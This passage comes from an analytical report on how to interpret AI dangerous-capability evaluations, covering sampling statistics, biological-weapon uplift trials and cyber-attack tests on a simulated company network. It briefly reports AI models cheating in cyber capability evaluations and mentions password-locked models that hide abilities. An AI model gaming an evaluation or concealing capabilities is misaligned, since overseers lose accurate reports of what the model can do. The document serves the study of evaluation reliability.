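without contradicting the test at the 95% level. When N equals n, that is 95%. When the attacker makes a tenth as many attempts as the tester, it is 26%. To keep it below 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make, or roughly 5,840 failures for an attacker who tries 100 times.

At about $10 a run, 5,840 runs of an automated hacking task would cost less than $60,000, which a large developer can easily afford. It would not be practical to put 5,840 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work.

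*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each query. A query that usually gets a harmless answer might get a harmful one once in a thousand tries. For some harmful answers, researchers can calculate that probability from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small set of queries, fitted a curve to them, and extrapolated to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

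Misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on results from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the main test of the method, which covered several sizes of test set, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these underestimates are the dangerous errors.

The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the small one and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. It also works best when the harmful answer is a short text whose probability a researcher can compute. No such text exists for a 20-hour attack on a network, so testers still have to count successes and failures.

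### Power and stopping rules

A developer who wants to claim inability should have to prove it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this with a one-sided test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. She claims inability only if the results would be improbable under that assumption, usually with a probability below 5%. If all n attempts fail, that probability is at most (1 − p₀)^n (*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, 2026).

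The test can also fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Its power is the chance that it clears such a model. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the tester requires 299 failures in 299 attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will pass 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 22% of the time. Running 473 attempts and allowing one success raises the power for a model at 0.1% to 92%, while a model at the threshold still passes less than 5% of the time. A developer who uses this rule can claim only that the model rarely does the task, not that it cannot.

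Some tests have no power. If the threshold is a 1% success rate and the tester makes ten attempts, a model at the threshold has a 0.90 probability of failing all ten, so no result could support a claim of inability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. A developer can avoid this by calculating power before the test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that calculating power afterwards from the observed results adds no information beyond the p-value, and instead gives the smallest effect its design could reliably have detected.

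Testers can make fewer attempts by checking the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester tracks how probable the results so far would be under one success rate, divided by how probable they would be under a lower one. If the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, each failure lowers the ratio by a little under 1% (a factor of 0.99/0.999), and each success multiplies it by 10. The tester claims inability if the ratio falls to 1/20 and gives up the claim if it rises to 20.

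If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can stop after 332 attempts, whereas the fixed test that tolerates one success requires 473. If the model succeeds once, she needs about 254 more failures, so her test can run longer than the fixed one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

The tester must choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose she wants 299 failures in a row, and each time the model succeeds she finds some fault with the set-up and starts counting again. Even if the model's true success rate is 1%, she will get 299 failures in a row after about 1,900 attempts on average.

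Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 capabilities at the 5% level and the model is exactly at the threshold on all of them, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which raises the number of failures needed for each from 299 to 597 when the threshold is 1%. The correction is worth making if the developer publishes a list of cleared capabilities, since any entry could be wrong. It is unnecessary for a single claim that the model lacks all 20, because a model with even one of them would have to fail every attempt at that one for the claim to be made.

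### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

A 95% limit doesn't tell a reader how much to change her opinion. For that, she has to compare how probable the result was under two hypotheses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, makes this comparison for tests that count harmful answers, and the same mathematics applies to failed attempts at a dangerous task. Let p_u be the rate in an unsafe model and p_s the rate in an acceptably safe one. A clean result is one with no harmful answers in n trials, and its likelihood ratio is

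Λ₀ = (1 − p_u)^n / (1 − p_s)^n

The reader multiplies her previous odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero should nearly convince her that the model is safe.

Kaur's main example has 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, with rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the safe one. The unsafe model produces a clean result 59.4% of the time and the safe one 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A reader who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should therefore lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 50% to 44% after 520 clean trials.

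The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the choice of two rates so close together. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, the same 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.009. If the alternative to a 0.1% rate is a model that cannot do the task at all, the ratio is 0.59. So 520 clean trials can almost settle whether the rate is as high as 1%, but they are only weak evidence about whether it is as high as 0.1%. Kaur chose a halving of the rate because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

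The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that the scoring rule stays fixed, and that only two success rates are possible. Readers usually consider many rates possible and would have to average over them. A run of failures is evidence about use outside the test only if the test resembles that use.

Kaur calculates that certifying one model takes far fewer trials than comparing two. If a model gives no harmful answers in 299 trials, a tester can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at the usual 5% significance level, and seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined are at least that large. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight suites contains. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. These figures depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, and some of the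 suites don't measure harmful answers, including one that measures how often models refuse safe requests.

### Better procedures instead of more trials

The harm rate in Kaur's formula depends on how the tester runs the test as well as on the model. Kaur therefore rewrites the formula with q₁, the chance that the procedure gets a success from a model that has the dangerous ability, and q₀, the chance that it gets one from a model that is acceptable:

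Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

In an invented example, a skilled team working on a model for a week would succeed with 90% of capable models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team's failure is then one ninth as likely if the model is capable as if it is acceptable (0.1/0.9). A tester who sends single prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding on a capable model and 0.05% on an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 prompts, all unsuccessful, to provide equally strong evidence.

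A high success rate with capable models does not by itself make a team's failure strong evidence of inability. If the team would succeed with 90% of capable models and also with 85% of acceptable ones, it is two thirds as likely to fail with a capable model as with an acceptable one. Five failed campaigns of that kind provide slightly less evidence than one by the first team. Readers therefore need to know how often an attack works on acceptable models as well as on capable ones, and developers who report only how often it works omit the comparison.

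To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. A password-locked model could serve as the control, but if the ability is harder to elicit from the new model than from the control, the estimate of q₁ will be too high and the clean result will look like stronger evidence than it is. q₀ is harder to estimate because someone has to decide which models count as acceptable.

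Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. Entering n = 100 in the formula would greatly overstate the evidence. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without the first expert's notes.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

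Developers often run a model several times on each task in a fixed set. Runs of the same task are not independent, as with the ten runs on one simulated network, because a single obstacle can cause every failure.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. When ρ is 0, repeated runs of one task are as informative as runs of new tasks. When ρ is 1, every run of a task has the same result, so the repeats add nothing. For n tasks with m runs each, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is approximately

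nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 500/5.5, or about 91.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents on two benchmarks, usually 64 times per question. Correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. Neither benchmark measures dangerous capabilities, so these figures are only a guide.

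Repeating the same task soon stops adding much evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated runs of one task are never worth more than 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between those runs. At a correlation of 0.5, 50 tasks are therefore worth at most 100 trials, however often each is repeated. A tester who has 500 runs available would do better to run 250 tasks twice, which is worth about 333 trials, or 500 tasks once, which is worth 500.

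When all 500 runs fail, the developer can't estimate ρ from them because the results never vary. It has to take an estimate from easier tasks or another model. If the developer treats the 500 failures as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.6%. If it counts them as 91 independent trials instead, the limit is 3.2%.

Kaur warns that the figure of 91 is only an approximation when there are no successes. A better method gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, this method puts the upper limit on the average rate at about 2.0%. The approximation therefore overcorrects here, but a developer who ignores dependence still claims a limit less than a third of what it should be.

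Dependence between attempts also affects what an average success rate means. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand works every time. The second case is worse if attackers talk to each other, because one who finds the prompt can give it to the rest. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating some prompts many times, though new prompts are better for estimating the average.

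Tasks can also resemble one another, especially if testers generate them from a few templates. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, a correlation of only 0.1 within each group cuts the test's effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. Extra tasks therefore add little evidence unless they differ from the existing ones.

### What software engineers found in 1993

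Engineers who certify aircraft software had already faced this problem. Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an engineer could conclude when a program had never failed in testing. A software failure in their argument corresponds to a model's success at a dangerous task.

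They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the engineer begins with no opinion about that rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The engineer can be 95% confident of only another 53 hours. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she would have to test for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

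The same reasoning applies to a model's attempts. If a tester begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then sees 299 failures, the next 300 attempts have an even chance of including at least one success. This is lower than the 95% calculated earlier because it averages over all possible rates, while the earlier figure assumed the highest rate the test had not excluded.

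An engineer could start with a more favourable opinion of the program, but Littlewood and Strigini show that her final confidence would then come almost entirely from that opinion and not from the test. Suppose she wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours, and she can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, she would need to believe before the test that the chance was 45.8%, and the test would raise it by about four percentage points.

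They also considered evidence from outside the test, such as a company's record with similar products. If a company has built ten products with the same method and all ten met the requirement, an engineer with no other information should estimate an 11/12 (92%) chance that the next one will too. That record helps but falls far short of certainty, and combining it with a clean test adds only a little more confidence. They concluded that better statistics could not solve the problem because there was too little evidence.

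Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, but in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results.

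AI testers face the same shift when they automate thousands of runs. If an automated grader detects only 60% of real successes, zero recorded successes in 2,995 runs gives an upper limit on the success rate of 0.17% instead of 0.1%. If the grader never detects a certain kind of success, more runs will not reveal it.

When nobody can test a component well enough, one practical response is to rely on it less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate protection. A developer could likewise claim only as low a success rate for its model as its tests support, and rely on other safeguards to cover the remaining risk.

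### Rare successes and rare attempts

For software that continuously controls a dangerous process, Littlewood and Strigini count failures per hour. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they use the probability that it fails when needed. A reactor may run for decades without an emergency, and those decades do not show that the shutdown system works.

Dangerous uses of AI differ in a similar way. The expected number of successes in a year is

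people who try × attempts per person × success rate per attempt

and a test measures only the last of these. Suppose criminals use a model for a million automated attacks a year and it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. That makes 100 successful attacks. Now suppose one group every ten years tries to make a biological weapon with the model's help, and has a 50% chance of succeeding. That makes one success every twenty years, even though the model is far more useful to that group than to any one of the criminals.

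The tester needs 29,956 failures to rule out the criminals' success rate but only five to rule out the group's. A model with a 50% success rate would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Testing for a rare catastrophe therefore doesn't always take a huge number of trials. But if a single success would be terrible enough, the developer may want to rule out a rate well below 50%, which takes more trials.

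Records of ordinary use cannot replace the test. If one conversation in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such conversation. A developer who finds no dangerous help in that sample has probably learned nothing about how the model would respond to such a person.

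## Evidence on mass-casualty weapons, where the real task cannot be tested

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testers can never observe the criterion, which is whether a group can make the weapon with a model's help. Five failed attempts in a row would be strong evidence against a 50% chance of making a biological weapon, but even one attempt would be a crime, and a success could kill people. Developers therefore have to argue from substitutes for the real task.

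History provides little evidence for checking the substitutes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), takes its historical figures from a database of plots by terrorists and other non-state groups. In 89 biological plots, the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. They used one in 23 cases, none of which caused 100 or more casualties. Only 11 of 387 chemical plots caused that many. The database's compilers described it in 2021, so most of these plotters had no capable language model, and their record cannot show how much one would have helped.

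### How close each substitute comes

SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, ranks the available evidence in four tiers in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, tests that run on a computer, uplift studies in real laboratories, and incidents and near-misses. Demonstrations, such as a transcript of one alarming conversation, have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way to present evidence rather than a type of evidence. Even an incident might not be conclusive. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already, so investigators would have to show that the model's help made the difference.

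The second tier is broad, and studies in which experts grade written attack plans do not clearly fit in it. The table ranks the substitutes in finer steps, starting with the one furthest from a real attack.

| Substitute | What testers observe | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers exam questions | Someone could use the answers and do the physical work |
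| Agent task | A model completes digital steps, such as designing DNA with software | Someone could complete the physical steps |
| Expert grading of plans | People write attack plans with and without a model | A plan with a higher grade is more likely to work |
| Laboratory trial with harmless materials | People do laboratory work with and without a model | The result carries over to dangerous materials and to the steps that the trial left out |

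Tests that more closely resemble the real task cost more. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a laboratory study with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study every year, but not for every new model. A closer substitute can also give worse evidence if researchers choose the wrong participants or make the task too hard. SecureBio warns that people may then read the result as "no risk" when the study could not have detected a risk.

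SecureBio, which makes tests and so has an interest in the matter, argues that inexpensive tests are still useful for ruling out danger. If a model does badly on a knowledge test after serious elicitation, it probably cannot coach a novice through the work. This argument is reasonable for a novice who depends on the model for everything, but weaker for a trained biologist, who may need help with only one step. In either case, it applies only while models fail the tests.

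### What biology benchmarks can still measure

Many of the tests no longer serve that purpose. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, conclude that many benchmark tasks have stopped being informative. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version of the model, the chance of a correct answer is

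P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the guessing floor, c, to 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options and to 0 for a free-response question.

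Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and every question has four options and a discrimination of 1.5. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, both models succeed more than 99% of the time, so the question barely helps to show which is better. On a hard question with a difficulty of 2.5, the weaker model succeeds 49% of the time and the stronger one 76%. A benchmark is saturated when most of its questions are too easy to distinguish the models being compared.

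Ellison and colleagues found that some tasks still separate the models, and they call these the "discriminating frontier". Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which a total score can hide. If a benchmark has 90 questions that every good model answers correctly and ten hard ones, a rise in the total from 92 to 97 looks small, but it may mean that a new model answered seven of the hard questions where an earlier one answered two.

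*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers more than 5,000 questions and 192 models, notes that a question has no usable difficulty estimate if nearly every model passes or fails it, and that having few test-takers makes this worse. Only a few models are at the frontier, so the estimates are least certain for the hardest questions, which matter most. A benchmark may also rely on a small number of questions to tell models apart. Of the benchmarks compared in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the biology part of WMDP did so most heavily. A wrong answer key for one of those questions could distort a comparison more than many errors in the others.

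Ellison and colleagues' analysis supports the inference that newer models can do biology tasks that older ones could not. It doesn't establish that those tasks matter for weapons, and Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks only as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

A model's score on a test does not reliably predict even the score of a novice who uses the model. SecureBio gave parts of its Virology Capabilities Test to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% in a study by Scale AI, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices may have had older models, which could explain part of the gap. But if most of the gap is real, the novices got only about half the score the models could have given them, on a test where they only had to pass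 on an answer.

The same study shows that uplift can still be large. Across eight sets of digital biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. These results support the claim that an attacker could hand over much of the digital work to a model, but they provide no evidence about the rest.

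### Amazon's graded attack plans

Gupta and colleagues studied all four kinds of weapon by having non-experts write attack plans, which specialists then graded. They set limits on participants' training. In biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have completed a major or minor in the life sciences. Participants in the nuclear group needed no courses and could have taken at most two.

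They excluded complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They also excluded trained scientists, because experts can already plan an attack. This exclusion is harder to defend, because it leaves out people who are almost capable of an attack, and SecureBio expects those people to attack first.

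The study had 527 usable participants, although the group sizes add up to 531. Each weapon type had three groups of between 35 and 49 people:

- The crossover group planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with a pre-release model.
- The control group planned for one session with only the internet.
- The treatment group planned for one session with the model.

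Gupta and colleagues use these groups to measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and first-day plans written without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans on the second day. Nobody revised a plan with only the internet, so some of that improvement could come from four more hours of work.

At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They rated each stage for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. They also estimated the chances that the whole plan would lead to delivery of the weapon and to mass casualties.

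The main decision rule counts uplift as material if, on at least one measure, both generative and revisionist uplift are statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and are at least 10% of the measure's range. Gupta and colleagues report confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They found none for biological or nuclear weapons, and for chemical weapons they found some improvement in the operational side of revised plans but none in the science. However, their written account of the radiological result describes significant generative uplift on technical measures but no revisionist uplift, which the rule also requires. Amazon added training data and content filters to address the problem, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

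The negative result for biology is weaker than it looks. The technical experts estimated, on average, that biological plans made with the model's help had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The rule requires a difference of 10 percentage points between plans made with and without the model, so these estimates could not have triggered it even if the plans made without the model had no chance at all. Even a fivefold rise, from 0.5% to 2.6%, would fall short of the threshold.

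The security experts put the same chance at 19.6%, more than seven times as high. Gupta and colleagues' separate criterion for reliability compares the lower of the two averages with a threshold based on past plots, which is 4% for mass casualties in biology. The model falls below that threshold on the technical experts' estimate but would exceed it on the security experts' estimate.

Graded plans are good evidence of what a non-expert can put on paper. The model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the rated chemical cases, yet the study did not confirm material uplift for chemical weapons. Good instruction from a model therefore doesn't guarantee a better plan than a person could write with a search engine. The plans show less about execution, because nobody carried them out, and Gupta and colleagues accept that the experts' estimates are projections. A disagreement of seven to one suggests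 that at least one group of experts was badly wrong.

Researchers could safely test whether such grades predict success by using a harmless laboratory procedure. Experts would grade people's plans for the procedure, and those people would then try to carry out their plans. If higher-graded plans did not succeed more often, developers would have little reason to rely on grades for dangerous plans.

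The participants also had little in common with a committed attacker. They played a character from a one-page profile and had only a few hours, whereas a real attacker might plan for months. Gupta and colleagues told the graders to allow for the time pressure, but the graders could not supply the ideas that a more determined person would have had.

### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public study to test the physical step directly. It found no benefit from models on its main outcome, as 5.2% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The strength of this evidence depends on what the tasks required.

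The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask anyone for help. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

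The models seemed to help most with growing cells. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they finished about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and people who are doing well may be more likely to keep attending.

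Few participants finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. If either pair of rates had been correct, the trial would have had enough successes for a clear answer.

The later analysis of all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the statistical model estimated 1.32 because it also used results from tasks where AI models did help. This is a sensible way to analyze a small trial, but the result depends on assuming that the tasks have something in common.

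This trial is evidence for the inference from a model's advice to a novice's laboratory work, but not for the whole path to a weapon. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and could not study the tasks between sessions. An attacker would lack the equipped laboratory but might have years to practise. These differences affect how often people succeed, but it is hard to tell whether they would raise or lower the ratio between the groups' success rates.

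### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no uplift

A standard significance test assumes that the models make no difference, and a small trial often cannot reject that assumption even when it is false. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the internet group succeeded so rarely, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

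An earlier, smaller RAND study compared 15 teams that planned biological attacks with or without models from 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, it found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, only a very large effect could have reached significance.

Equivalence testing starts instead from the assumption that the true uplift is at least Δ, the smallest that would matter, and the researcher needs data that reject it. The full procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease, but a claim of safety needs only the first. If U is the observed ratio of success rates and SE is the standard error of its logarithm, she can reject an uplift of Δ or more at the 5% level when

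(ln Δ − ln U) / SE > 1.645

In Hong and colleagues' trial, SE is about 0.65, so the left side is 2.8 for a Δ of 5 and 1.4 for a Δ of 2. This agrees with their confidence interval, which excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. These figures are approximate because the formula is less accurate with only nine successes.

The formula also gives the size of a conclusive trial. If models make no difference and 6.6% of novices succeed, an eight-week trial would need about 640 people per group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Ruling out a fivefold increase would take about 120 per group. With an easier task that 30% of novices complete, about 105 per group would be enough to rule out a doubling. But novices need less help with an easier task, so it may be a poorer guide to the hard steps in making a weapon.

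Gupta and colleagues did not run an equivalence test either. They did not detect material uplift in biology, but without such a test this does not show that there was none. Their correction for multiple comparisons adds to the concern, because the researchers had to prove uplift rather than its absence, so the correction made the model easier to clear. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks in uplift studies, and recommend also reporting the uncorrected results.

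### Tacit skill

One explanation for Hong and colleagues' result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot get from text. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how even moving a liquid with a pipette depends on the angle, the speed and the thickness of the liquid, and may take a student more than 50 attempts. On this view, a model that writes perfect instructions removes only a small part of the difficulty.

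Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The trial gives some support to Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what text cannot. The models also gave wrong information about DNA sequences and reagents, which practice at the bench would not have corrected.

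Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations with the models and reached a similar conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier. In one comparison, a 2026 model chose the right DNA pieces and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen wrongly. This weakens any argument that the old result applies to new models, but it doesn't show that novices would have succeeded with the better advice, since they might have failed at the next step.

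In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall, so helping with a few steps changes little. But by the same arithmetic, a model that raised the chance at every step by a factor of 1.4, to 70%, would raise the overall chance from 0.8% to 8.2%, about tenfold. Hong and colleagues' results give no sign that gains multiply this way, since their estimate for the three-task sequence was no higher than for a single typical task. Still, a small average uplift per step does not show that the uplift for a whole project is small.

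Automation could also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with some breakdowns. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory. A developer that relies on tacit skill as a barrier should still say whether its claim covers people who can use such a laboratory.

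### Estimating uplift for newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. SecureBio reports that Active Site, which ran the 2025 trial, plans follow-up studies. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls its result a "snapshot" to compare with future ones. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and could presumably afford such a trial, but Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports broader aims for the lab, which are to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

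If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably do so too. But a finding of little uplift becomes less relevant with every new model, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial were already more than a year old by autumn 2026.

SecureBio suggests a way to update old trials cheaply. Researchers would look for what it calls "correlates of uplift", test results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where a blood measurement can stand in for protection against a disease. If participants failed because a model gave bad advice about one method, researchers could build a test of that method and run it on each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version, which predicts uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

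U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past uplift studies. A developer would run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a limit set in advance.

There are far too few trials to estimate these weights. Hong and colleagues let participants switch between models from three companies, so their trial gives one uplift figure for all the models together, which is not enough to estimate even one weight with any confidence. Saturated benchmarks would not help, because their scores hardly vary between new models. SecureBio's version is more practical for now, since one trial can reveal many specific mistakes, and testers can check whether a new model still makes them. If it doesn't, one known reason why novices failed no longer applies, and the developer could not cite the 2025 trial as evidence that the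 model gives novices little help.

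## Evidence on cyber attack and AI research, where some real outcomes can be observed

In cyber attack and AI research, testers can observe some real outcomes, such as intruders breaking into companies and reviewers rejecting papers. They can therefore compare a model's score with something closer to the outcome they care about, whereas nobody can check a biology test against real attempts to build a weapon. So far, scores have matched these outcomes better in cyber attack than in AI research.

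### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can sustain a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of four subnets and about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones so that testers can see how far a failed run got. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

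The network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often have. Models are also not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from Claude Mythos Preview's results only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access. Success on this network is enough to show that a model can attack similarly easy targets, but the missing defences would matter for a stronger claim.

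| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The zero for Opus 4.6 follows from AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 31%, not the 26% calculated earlier for ten failures, because these intervals leave 2.5% of the probability beyond each end.

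The intervals are wide and apply only to further runs on the same network, but the results still allow some comparisons. If Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally capable, Mythos Preview would get all six of their successes only about one time in 185. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is much less certain. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would have an 18% chance of getting at least six.

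The number of steps completed is further evidence. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. But as AISI points out, where a model gets stuck does not show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Cheating can also inflate completion counts. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it matters whether testers checked the transcript of every completed run.

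GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview have the same score, though Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten runs are too few to distinguish models this close. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes code that exploits a flaw. Their agreement with AISI's results suggests that the jump in ability was not limited to one simulated network, but all of this evidence comes from tests.

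### Putting the missing defences back

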